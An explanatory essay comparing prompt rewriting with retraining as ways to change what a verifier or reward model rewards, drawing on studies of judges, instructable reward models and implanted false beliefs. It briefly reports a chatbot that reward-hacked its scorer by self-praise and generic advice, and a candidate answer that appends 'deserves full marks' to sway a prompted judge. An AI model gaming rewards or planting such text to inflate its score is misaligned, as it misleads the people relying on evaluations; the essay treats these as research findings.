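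Rewriting the prompt changes what the scorer rewards when the model is recent and capable and can check the criterion by reading, because the prompt then determines nearly all of the target. The vaguer the wording, the more the weights determine the target. They can determine nearly all of it when the prompt contradicts something in which the model has high confidence, and a firmer instruction then recovers only part of the loss. With GPT-4o, the most explicit instruction still left a 34-point gap on SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the right verdict requires ignoring the model's prior knowledge, which would change the weights so that the judges follow the prompt.

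## What does it take to give a trained verifier a new criterion?

An ordinary trained verifier's criterion is in its weights, not in editable text, so changing it normally requires new labels and more training. An engineer can give the verifier a new problem just by typing it in. A new subject, such as chemistry for a verifier trained on mathematics, falls between these two cases.

### New problems and new subjects

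Whether a trained verifier can handle a new problem without further training depends on its training set. A verifier trained on number puzzles with many different targets should handle a target of 30 even if 30 never came up in training. If every training puzzle had the target 24, the verifier could have learned to match the labels without using the target as an input, and it would probably keep judging positions by whether they can make 24.

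In a new subject, the stated criterion is still "correct", but the mistakes look different. The evidence on transfer is mixed. The process model that Lightman and colleagues trained on mathematics beat a majority vote by about eight points on school chemistry, while the process reward models in Liu's comparison did no better than a majority vote on graduate-level science. One possible reason is that school chemistry involves a lot of calculation, so a verifier that can spot algebra mistakes is still useful, whereas answers to graduate-level questions more often fail because of a factual error. But the two studies used different proposers and verifiers, so comparing them can't settle how well mathematical training transfers.

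Math-Shepherd labels a step by finishing the solution from there several times and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer. The procedure needs only problems whose final answers a program can check, so an engineer could switch from mathematics to chemistry, run the same code and train on the labels without anyone reading a step. It can't supply a new criterion, because every label would still depend on reaching the right answer.

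### Four steps to a new criterion

Suppose a tutoring company has a process reward model that scores mathematical steps for correctness, and it now wants the search to return solutions that a beginner can follow. Its engineers would have to do four things:

1. Write new label definitions.
2. Collect labels that follow them.
3. Train the verifier on those labels.
4. Check that the old standard no longer decides the scores.

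Writing the definitions takes the least labour, but it requires some hard choices. Someone has to decide whether a correct step that skips two lines of algebra is negative or neutral, and whether a clear solution with a small error should score higher than a correct one that no beginner could read. Existing labels rarely settle these questions. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that most preference datasets record which answer a labeller chose but not why, and that many public ones don't document their criteria. If longer answers usually won, the labellers may have valued detail, or they may have valued accuracy that happened to take more words. A model trained on their choices may learn to favour length.

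For the second step, the company can reuse its old solutions if some are easy to follow and others aren't, but it needs new labels. PRM800K, the largest set of human step labels described so far, has about 800,000. If one label takes half a minute, labeling that many takes some 6,700 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. Preference datasets for chatbots can be larger. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) count 1,418,091 preference annotations behind Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat in *SALMON*. Meta collected them weekly over five rounds so that the reward model kept up with the changing chatbot's answers. These sets had to teach a model much of what it knows about judging answers, so one extra criterion might need far fewer labels.

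Then the engineers have to decide what to do with the old labels during training. Suppose the old set contains 40,000 correct solutions that skip steps, all with the label 1, and the company adds 2,000 similar solutions with the label 0. If the verifier can't tell the two groups apart, its average loss is lowest when it gives them all the share of 1s among them, which is

$$\frac{40{,}000}{42{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

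The new labels hardly lower the score. The company has to discard the old labels, replace them, or give the new ones much more weight. It could instead start from the old verifier and train only on the new labels. That avoids the conflict between labels, but the verifier may still apply the old standard to kinds of solution missing from the new set.

An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this. Let *a* be the share of test pairs on which the old and new criteria prefer the same answer, and let *f* be the share of the remaining pairs on which the retrained verifier follows the new criterion. If it judges all the agreed pairs correctly, its accuracy under the new criterion is

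$$a + (1-a)f.$$

If the old and new criteria agree on 90 per cent of random pairs (*a* = 0.9), a verifier that learned nothing new scores 90 per cent on those pairs, and one that follows the new criterion on only half of the pairs where they disagree scores 95. The test should therefore consist of pairs where the criteria disagree, such as a terse correct solution and a longer one that explains every step. Finding 200 of them means judging about 2,000 random pairs.

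### Getting by with fewer labels

A language model can write the labels instead of people. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a verifier on a prompted judge's scores, with no human labels. The tutoring company could do the same with its new criterion in the judge's prompt, and would then pay mainly for computing time. But the verifier would learn the criterion as the judge applies it, and a judge may not apply an unusual one. When Lee and colleagues swapped the reference answers, GPT-4o rejected nearly every candidate.

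Engineers can also use a few hundred labelled problems to write criteria for a prompted judge, without changing its weights. Weir, Sanders and colleagues did this in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026). They suspected that a general-purpose language model finds mistakes more easily with a list of specific errors than with a general instruction to find errors. They built such a list, or rubric, for each of software, competition mathematics and chemical engineering. Each rubric drew on 450 to 800 problems, a fifth of which they held out for testing.

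The list comes from failed attempts. A language model first shortens each attempt to the steps that affected its final answer, because reasoning models try and abandon many ideas, and an abandoned idea isn't an error in the solution. A language model then compares the shortened attempt with the correct solution and records what went wrong, with a description of at most 25 words, a keyword, and details that help to recognise the same error elsewhere. The finished rubrics had about 250 items each. To judge a new attempt, the model picks the keywords that apply to it, checks only the items under those keywords, and marks the attempt as wrong if any item matches.

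Weir and colleagues report that the rubrics raised accuracy at classifying attempts by up to 11.6 per cent, mostly because the judge caught more errors. They also used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training Qwen3-4B. The resulting accuracy came close to that of training in which a program checked every final answer, and the method used less than 20 per cent as many known correct answers.

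The one-match rule makes the judge strict. If 20 items apply to a sound attempt, and each wrongly matches it 1 per cent of the time, independently, about 18 per cent of sound attempts fail. The main experiments also test correctness, so they are better evidence that a rubric can easily extend a verifier's existing standard to a new subject than that it can teach the verifier a new standard. The tutoring company would need a few hundred solutions that had confused beginners, each paired with a clearer version, and the method might then work in much the same way.

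### How much of the old learning survives?

Retraining a verifier takes less work if its old knowledge is useful for the new goal. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a commenter imagined the chess program Stockfish with the goal of collecting pawns, and expected little of its existing knowledge to help. Stockfish would need shortcuts for collecting pawns as good as the ones it has for winning. The commenter thought these might not exist, and that finding them would probably take a separate learning process from scratch.

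The commenter also expected the loss of efficiency to be much greater than a factor of ten. One example was sorting. A program that sorts ten different numbers by shuffling them at random until they are in order needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Quicksort, a standard method that exploits the structure of the problem, needs a few dozen comparisons.

Rohin Shah raised a related doubt with Wentworth. If a system only ever pursues one goal, he asked, why wouldn't training fill it with shortcuts that work for that goal alone? Wentworth answered that he had in mind a system that formulates subgoals and runs a search subroutine on them. An ordinary process reward model is closer to the system in Shah's question, because all its training labels follow a single criterion.

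Earlier in the exchange, Wentworth had argued that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. His example was a maze, but the argument also applies to chess. A player who wants pawns still has to know how the pieces move and which of them the opponent is threatening. Wentworth also included subgoals that help with almost any goal, and general concepts that many kinds of mind would learn.

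A verifier's knowledge divides in a similar way. Reading notation, checking algebra and noticing that step 5 contradicts step 2 rely on knowledge of the environment, which should help with almost any judgement about mathematics. How much a missing justification counts is knowledge of the goal, and so is the estimate that Math-Shepherd trains, the chance that a solution will end in the right answer. The tutoring company can keep most of both kinds of knowledge, because a clear solution still has to be correct. If it wanted to detect solutions copied from a textbook, the estimate of success would be nearly useless, and even the ability to check algebra would help only a little.

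The toy game agent gives some support to each side. Changing at most 1 per cent of its weights was enough to give it a new goal, so it could presumably reuse most of what it had learned about its world unchanged. But finding those changes took 50 million further steps of play. A direct test for verifiers would be to train two on the same new criterion, one starting from the old verifier and the other from the underlying language model, and compare how many labels each needed.

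### Reward models that read their criterion

Old and new labels no longer conflict if every training example states the criterion used to label it. A long proof that explains each step can then have a high label under "easy to follow" and a low one under "brief", so the model must use the criterion to predict both labels. Instructable reward models apply this idea. Their score $s_w(y; x, c)$ depends on a written criterion $c$, as a prompted scorer's does. The models described here score whole replies, so they are closer to outcome reward models than to process reward models.

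In SALMON, an early example from 2023, Sun and colleagues wanted to train a chatbot with almost no human labels. They had a language model write two replies to each prompt, then asked it which reply better followed a written principle, such as being concise or honest. The strength of the preference was the difference between the log probabilities of the two choices. They then asked again with the replies in the other order and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position.

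Each training example for the reward model combined a prompt, two replies and a random handful of principles, some of them turned into their opposites. The principle on which the replies differed most decided which reply counted as better. If $y^+$ is the better reply and $y^-$ the worse one under criterion *c*, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_w(y^+; x, c) - s_w(y^-; x, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

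The loss falls as the score that should be higher rises further above the other. Only the most decisive principle affects the label, so the model learns to find that principle in the list but gets little practice weighing several against one another.

The opposites matter because, without them, a model could match most of the labels by ignoring the principles and preferring generally good replies. How much an opposite helps depends on its wording. The conciseness principle favors a reply that conveys the necessary information succinctly, while its negative version favors one that avoids addressing the task. A short, evasive answer satisfies the negative version, so this pair does little to prepare the model for an engineer who later writes "prefer long answers".

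Sun and colleagues used the finished reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter chatbot by reinforcement learning. In early runs, the chatbot picked up three habits that earned high scores without improving its replies: it gave general advice instead of solving the problem, praised its own answers, and added unrequested lessons, such as a second worked example after a mathematics solution. Sun and colleagues wrote an extra principle against each habit and added all three to the reward model's input, without changing its weights. The usual remedy would be to collect new preference labels and retrain the reward model.

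They describe these additions as markedly effective, but only from preliminary experiments. Someone also had to notice each habit in the chatbot's replies before anyone could forbid it. Part of the objective stayed outside the text, in code that added bonuses for length and for replies in several languages.

The finished chatbot scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, against 6.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat. Its human supervision consisted of six worked examples and 31 principles, while LLaMA-2-Chat used 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million preferences. Because the comparison is between two entire training recipes, we can't tell how much of the result came from the instructable reward model.

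### Testing on principles the model hasn't seen

SALMON showed that one reward model could follow its designers' principles. To test how well a reward model follows principles it wasn't trained on, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the logic, content, structure, style and tone of a text, and set 50 aside for a benchmark called RABench.

For each benchmark prompt, ten language models wrote replies while trying to follow the principle. Four other models then scored and ranked the replies, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking in which most of the four supported every pairwise preference. Two people checked each ranking, and only those that both accepted were kept, which left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

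The two people agreed on 89 per cent of the rankings. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, implying that chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement. Both people accepted most of what they saw, so their check was good at removing clear errors but was weaker evidence that they would have ranked the replies the same way themselves. The standard in RABench is largely the shared judgement of four language models.

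Existing reward models did poorly on it. Most had not been trained to read a principle, so they could hardly have adapted to one. Even so, all the replies to a prompt were attempts to follow the same principle, and a model that simply preferred better writing might have ranked many of them correctly. The poor results suggest that judging general quality wasn't enough to rank the replies.

Yu and colleagues' reward model takes the principle, the prompt and a group of replies together, and writes out its reasoning, a score for each reply and a ranking. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 85 per cent on agreement with the reference judgements and 15 per cent on a complete and consistent format. Mistakes lower the reward more when the difference in quality is large. If the reference scores of three replies are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward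 more than swapping the last two.

They report that the model adapted well to the new principles without retraining, and that it did very well on an ordinary reward benchmark when given that benchmark's criterion as a principle. However, the 50 test principles come from the same hand-written list as the rest and describe qualities of ordinary prose. A criterion such as "prefer proofs that avoid contradiction" would be further from the principles used in training, as would one that rewards the opposite of what most readers value.

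### Giving the criterion as examples

Some criteria are easier to show than to describe. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model that takes its criterion from examples in its input. Each example is a prompt with two replies, one marked as preferred. The engineer changes the criterion by changing the examples, and the weights stay fixed.

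For every reply, the model outputs a utility *u* and a separate number that expresses its confidence. The probability that it prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their utilities:

$$\mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2).$$

During training, the usual loss would push μ towards 1 for every pair whose answer the model knows, however little the examples reveal. Hong and colleagues therefore add a penalty for certainty, with a weight that shrinks as the number of examples *N* grows. For one training pair, the loss is lowest at

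$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the best value is 0.92 after one example and 0.99 after 16, so the model learns to commit itself only as the evidence about the criterion builds up.

They tested the model on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a scorer picks the better of two replies and guessing scores 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a conventional reward model and a prompted Qwen3-4B for comparison.

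| Scorer | Chat | Safety | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-steered, 1 pair | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Example-steered, 8 pairs | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| Example-steered, 64 pairs | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| Conventional reward model | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 69.2 | 90.9 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 |

The rise from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent shows that the model uses its examples, and conventional reward models given the same examples did not improve. But the model needed 64 pairs to match both a plain prompt and a conventional reward model given no examples. The examples mostly recovered a general ability to judge quality that the other scorers already had. If each reply runs to 300 words, 64 pairs also add more than 38,000 words to the input, although the computer can reuse most of its work on that shared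 text from one candidate to the next.

Hong and colleagues also gave the model eight pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions and used its scores as the reward for training a small proposer. The proposer's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.2 to 53.8 per cent. It reached 50.4 per cent when the reward was an exact check of each answer, and 51.4 per cent with a conventional reward model. The steered model's lead over the conventional one was 12 problems out of 500, and a second version of the steered model, with a stronger penalty for certainty, brought the proposer to only 50.2 per cent. Since the conventional model did nearly as well with no mathematical examples, the experiment can't show that the eight pairs had much effect.

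Reversing the labels is a much better test, because a model that relies on a general sense of quality will then choose the wrong reply. Hong and colleagues marked the more harmful or dishonest reply in each example as preferred, and the model followed the reversed standard on up to 89 per cent of new pairs. A conventional reward model can't respond to such a change.

When only some of the examples were reversed, the model shifted its verdicts roughly in proportion. The rate at which it followed the reversed standard differed from the share of reversed examples by an average of about 10 percentage points with eight examples and about 8 with 64. The penalty for certainty accounts for much of this match. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, the average gap was 10 points with the penalty and 25 without it.

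A proportional response suits an engineer who wants a compromise between two standards, but it makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If one example in eight has the wrong label, a perfectly proportional model applies the wrong standard to about one new pair in eight, while a model that follows the majority of its examples is unaffected.

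## Is retraining a verifier a weaker form of retargeting than rewriting a prompt?

Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability with respect to a parameter, which can be almost anything an engineer can set. In one of their examples, a decision-maker has a single parameter, a number from 1 to 6. It picks outcome *A* if the number is 1 and outcome *B* otherwise, so changing the 1 to any other number retargets it from *A* to *B*.

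Suppose the number selects one of six scorers in a best-of-n search. The scorers could be six prompts for the same language model or six sets of weights from six training runs. If scorer 1 prefers long proofs and the other five prefer short ones, the search satisfies the definition in either case. A stricter form of the definition counts how many different rearrangements of the parameter redirect the system. That count is five in both cases because it leaves out the work of writing the prompts or training the weights, so calling one method weaker requires some other comparison.

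### Four measures

- **Reach** is the range of criteria that a method can give the scorer at all.
- **Precision** is how closely the scores follow the criterion, including on kinds of answer that nobody thought to mention.
- **Cost and speed** cover the labels, computing and time that each change takes.
- **Persistence** is how well the criterion survives new inputs, and who is able to change it.

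Retraining would be strictly weaker than prompting if it did worse on at least one of these measures and better on none.

### The case for "weaker"

The clearest difference is that rewriting a prompt is faster and cheaper than retraining a verifier. If someone wants a solution to one puzzle that avoids division, a prompt needs one more sentence, while training would need a set of labelled solutions for a criterion that applies once. Most trained judges can't follow that added sentence without retraining. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), most fine-tuned judges are inflexible, and Prometheus 2 is the only one it reviews that supports custom criteria.

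The gap between retraining a verifier and rewriting a prompt narrows if engineers fine-tune and store a small set of added weights for each criterion, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Switching between stored sets is then about as quick as switching prompts, although every new criterion still needs its own labels. A trained verifier can also narrow the gap by being cheaper to run. Suppose retraining costs $5,000 and produces a small verifier that scores a candidate for $0.001, while a large prompted model costs $0.01 per candidate. The verifier recovers its training cost after about 556,000 candidates, or fewer than 9,000 problems in a best-of-64 search.

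In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Seth Herd gives a more theoretical reason to prefer prompts. A language model learns by predicting text, and each prediction gives it detailed information about what came next, whereas a reward is a single number for how good the outcome was. Herd therefore expects concepts learned from prediction to be richer than goals learned from rewards, and more likely to carry over to new situations. He adds that language generalises fairly well because the surrounding words help fix each word's meaning. For example, the prompt "Prefer proofs that a beginner can follow, even if they are longer" excludes interpretations that a thousand labelled proofs might leave open.

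A commenter under the essay questioned the contrast. On one view of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training also draws on existing knowledge, because the rewards mostly select among behaviours that the model learned from text. Herd accepted this in his reply and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for his category. If the commenter is right, retraining a verifier is more like using examples to select a standard the model already has than building a new one, though it is still less explicit than stating the standard in a prompt.

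### Reading a rule and training on it

Several experiments have compared fine-tuning a language model with in-context learning, which means putting the material in the prompt, though none of them changed a scorer's criterion. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. One of their datasets describes invented celebrities, such as a woman who directed a certain film. The training sentences put the name first, and the test gives the description and asks for the name.

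The model chose the right name almost every time when the dataset was in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong because it preferred names it had been trained to predict. Similarly, a verifier trained on labels that penalize long algebraic solutions might not penalize short geometric ones, even though the same rule covers both.

Lampinen and colleagues largely repaired the failure by having a language model write out reversals and other consequences of the training material, then adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched in-context learning on the celebrity test and beat it on several others. So part of the gap comes from how engineers prepare the training set, and closing that part takes computing time rather than more human labels. The main experiments used nonsense words and a single model, and both methods did poorly when the training data included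 only one fact about a category.

Other comparisons favour fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models the grammar of invented formal languages. For most models, fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same language than putting up to 32 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned models of different sizes and makers also performed similarly, while in-context learning results varied widely. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. It used the same models and number of examples for both methods, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well outside their training domain.

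These results are compatible if fine-tuning works best on inputs that resemble its training data and in-context learning is better at drawing consequences from what the model has just read. In that case, prompting suits a criterion that must apply to kinds of candidates nobody foresaw better than retraining does, as long as somebody can write the criterion down.

### What else changes when the weights change

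Retargeting means changing what a search looks for while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Rewriting a prompt does this easily, because undoing the edit restores the old scorer. Retraining a verifier changes weights that the system may also use for other tasks.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether general post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, teaches models to prefer predictable writing when they judge short stories. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, it barely did, but it made the models more swayed by a story's length and by which story came first. When asked which text was more creative, they also no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Nobody had trained these models to judge, so the result doesn't show how often verifier training has such effects, but it does show that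 training can change how a model scores text in ways its developers didn't intend.

Trained scorers can also become less accurate when newer models write the answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers by older models that solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. The judges were less accurate on answers by newer models that solved 42 to 50 per cent, and this held for every training method and base model they used.

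Answers from stronger models may be harder to judge, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the training was out of date. Retraining on the newer answers and testing on the same material gives better evidence, and this raised accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge. Continuing to train the old judge did about as well as starting again for two of the three base models. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions not in their training data. A verifier's effective objective can therefore drift from the one its designers intended even if its weights stay fixed, because the answers it receives have changed.

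### Standards that words don't reach

An instruction works by pointing to a concept the model already has, and a model distinguishes concepts only as finely as its training required. If the texts it learned from mostly called short proofs elegant, it may have a single concept that covers both elegance and brevity, and "prefer elegant proofs" will point to that combined concept. Alignment researchers call this the pointer resolution problem. It can get worse as a model improves, because the combined concept may split into several sharper ones, and the same word could then refer to any of them.

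Training can sharpen a model's concepts, while a better prompt can only select or combine them. Labels on short, ugly proofs and long, elegant ones would teach the model to distinguish elegance from brevity. The labellers would need a good grasp of elegance themselves, since the model would otherwise learn their poor substitute for it. Herd thinks current models adequately understand an instruction to let a particular team shut them down, but concedes that he wouldn't trust them to understand "human flourishing" in every context.

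Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) formalised a version of this limit in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. In their idealised account, a network trained on many tasks uses its prompt as evidence about which of those tasks it has been given. A long enough prompt can lead it to perform any single task that had some probability in training. Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

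They illustrate this with small networks that trained on flips of coins with every possible bias. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the ideal predictor for this training gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

Now suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. A prompt with 20 heads and 80 tails brings the prediction to 0.21, and a longer one would bring it closer to 0.2.

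A different target is a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with equal chances. After three heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 80 per cent kind, and the right probability for another head is 0.79. A prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails leads the network to treat the coin as fair, so after three more heads it still predicts 0.51. No sequence of flips can get the network to treat the coin as one of these two while leaving open which one. Genewein and colleagues found that fine-tuning the weights could succeed where prompting failed.

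English can express far more than a sequence of heads and tails can, and one sentence can describe the two coins. Genewein and colleagues also admit that it is hard to tell what counts as a new task for a model trained on much of the internet. For a scorer, the theory suggests that a prompt will work for standards that people have often applied in writing and may fail for a standard with no precedent.

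*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, prompts of reasonable length can't steer any model with fixed weights to every possible set of answers, whatever data it was trained on. Such limits exist because there are far fewer short prompts than possible sets of answers. If a model has 50,000 tokens to choose from, about $2^{1561}$ different 100-token prompts are possible. There are $2^{2000}$ ways to label 2,000 answers "good" or "bad", so those prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the labellings. A model's 8 billion weights can be set in vastly more ways than a 100-token prompt can be written.

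Most of those labellings are random patterns that nobody would want as a criterion, so the proof matters only where a standard is real but irregular. The paper also shows that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. This gives training no clear advantage, since finding the best weights for even a tiny network is also NP-hard. More practically, the number of examples needed to know that a tuned prompt will work on new ones grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, so long scoring prompts need labelled data too.

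### Learning taste from examples

Taste in fiction may be a standard of this irregular kind. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to shared writing prompts, and paired the stories by the number of reader votes. Small models trained on 43,827 pairs agreed with the readers on 78 per cent of new pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73 per cent, and smaller prompted models on 56 to 60 per cent. Fein and colleagues chose the best of five handwritten prompts for the judges, and automatic prompt optimisation produced worse ones.

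*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar gap on a test of writing preferences. Fourteen prompted models averaged 53.9 per cent, hardly better than guessing, while trained reward models averaged 58.2. The judges in both studies date from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap. The prompted judges in *LitBench* also received no examples of the readers' choices, so that study compares a description with examples as well as a prompt with training.

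Another result suggests that putting a taste into words can lose some of it. When Fein and colleagues trained a scorer to write out its reasoning before choosing, agreement fell to 72 per cent. But the scorer had learned its reasoning from another language model, so the drop may instead be due to poor reasoning.

Examples can also teach the wrong objective. When Fein and colleagues trained a small model on more than a million pairs without balancing the lengths of the stories, agreement levelled off at 70 per cent and the model strongly preferred longer stories. Pairing stories regardless of when they were posted gave 65 per cent, perhaps because older stories had more time to gather votes. The smaller, filtered set taught the taste better, and its filters reflected the researchers' decisions about what the votes meant.

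### Standards the model resists

A prompted scorer may understand an instruction and still not apply it. Lee and colleagues found that several judges overrode a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned. Whether training would do better is easier to study with facts than with criteria. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B act on 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they either used the most convincing of 20 prompts or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

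Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the false claims in tasks such as programming an oven. Slocum and colleagues then challenged the claims by telling the models to reason from first principles, asking them to criticise a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, but the fine-tuned model usually kept it.

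Criticising a text is the test most like a scorer's work. In that test, the fine-tuned models typically missed the falsehood except in the least plausible claims. For example, a model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when criticising a text. Training may therefore give a scorer a criterion that it applies in some settings but not in others, particularly if the criterion contradicts something basic.

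A hybrid method gets some of the benefits of both retraining and prompting. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a small model once on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked place in the prompt. They aimed to make the model act on any new fact put there. Its success rate on facts not seen in training was 9 per cent without this fine-tuning, 65 per cent with 100 training facts, and 86 per cent with 10,000.

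These figures count an answer as a failure if it mentions that the fact came from the prompt. A scorer can mention its instructions without harm, so the 9 per cent understates how often an ordinary prompted scorer would comply. Under direct challenge, the hybrid did better than a prompt alone but worse than a model trained on the single fact in question. Instructable reward models are the scorers most like the hybrid, so the result suggests that they too may hold an unwelcome criterion less firmly than a verifier trained on it directly.

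### Who can change the standard

A prompted scorer receives its criterion and the candidate answer as one stream of text, so a candidate that ends with "this solution meets every requirement and deserves full marks" may influence how the model reads the criterion. An ordinary trained verifier has no written criterion to reinterpret, though a candidate can still score too high if it contains cues that the verifier overrates.

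Anyone who can edit the prompt can read and change its criterion. Changing a verifier requires access to its weights, and nobody can read its criterion directly. A company that lets customers choose their own standards will want a prompt, while an examination board that wants the same standard for everyone may prefer a trained verifier.

A prompt's effect can also change without an edit when the provider replaces the model that reads it. For example, the three Claude models that Asgari and colleagues tested differed widely in how strictly they applied the same general scale. A company that stores a verifier's weights avoids this problem.

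### Four changes compared

The table applies the measures to four changes and shows which method does better on each. No study has tested the first two changes on both kinds of scorer, so those rows are predictions. The third row relies on the assumption that scoring criteria behave like the facts in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

| Change | Reach | Precision | Cost and speed | Persistence |
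|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target number | Equal, if the verifier trained on varied targets | Equal, under the same condition | Equal, since the verifier needs no retraining | Irrelevant, because the target applies to one problem |
| Shortest correct solution | Equal | Prompt, but counting words in code beats both | Prompt | Retraining |
| Standard that contradicts the model's beliefs | Retraining, unless the contradiction is blatant | Retraining, though the strongest prompted judges may match it | Prompt, where it works | Retraining |
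| Taste known only from examples | Retraining | Retraining, by about five points on stories | Prompt | Retraining, until the style of the candidates changes |

Retraining isn't weaker in the strict sense, because it does better in some entries of the last two rows. It is the worse choice when the model already understands the criterion, the criterion doesn't conflict with what the model has learned, and people need it only briefly. Those conditions probably cover most of the changes engineers want to make, which may be why prompting looks like the stronger form in general.

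When a prompt fails, the engineer can also check the scores against the criterion written in it. A retrained verifier contains no written criterion to check, and its failure may come from the labels, the training or the base model.

### An experiment that would decide it

Some studies come close to a direct test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared fine-tuned judges with the base models they came from and found that training made their verdicts more robust, but it didn't give either group a new criterion. A deciding experiment would start from one base model and change the criterion for both kinds of scorer:

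1. A proposer writes 64 answers to each of 1,000 problems. The experimenters store these answers and use them throughout, so that differences between the scorers can't come from the proposer.
2. For each of the four changes, the experimenters keep the problems on which the old and new criteria put different answers first. They need an independent check of which answer is best under the new criterion. A program can check the number and the length, a deliberately altered answer key can supply the contradictory standard, and readers can choose the best story.
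3. The prompted scorer gets the new criterion in words, where words exist, together with some labelled examples. The fine-tuned scorer trains on the same examples and gets a neutral prompt. The number of examples rises from 8 to 64, 512 and 4,096, or as many as fit in the prompt.
4. Best-of-64 runs with each scorer, under the old criterion and the new one, and the experimenters record which answers it returns.

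The simplest result is the share of returned answers that change. A scorer that became erratic would also change many answers, so the experimenters should count how many changes go the right way. Let $H_{\text{old}}$ be the share of problems on which the search returned the best answer under the new criterion before the change, and $H_{\text{new}}$ the share afterwards. The fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

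$$g = \frac{H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}}{1 - H_{\text{old}}}.$$

If the old scorer happened to return the shortest solution for 20 per cent of problems and the new one does so for 68 per cent, *g* is 0.6. With 1,000 problems, a share near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between scorers would be hard to attribute to chance. The experimenters should also repeat each training run several times, because fine-tuning can give different results from the same data.

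Three further tests would measure persistence. The first replaces the stored answers with ones from a newer proposer. The second adds a sentence restating the old criterion to some candidates. The third gives the fine-tuned scorer a prompt that states the opposite of its training criterion, which would show whether the prompt or the weights control the score when they conflict. A record of labelling hours, computing time and days of delay would show how much work and time retargeting takes.

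If *g* is lower for the fine-tuned scorer than for the prompted one on all four changes, however many examples it gets, and it does no better in the persistence tests, retraining is the weaker method. If it overtakes the prompted scorer on the contradictory standard or on taste, that claim is false, and engineers could use the number of examples it needed to judge when retraining is worthwhile. That number also bears on the dispute over Herd's argument. A fine-tuned scorer that needs only a few dozen examples has probably selected a standard the base model already had, while one that needs thousands probably had to learn it.
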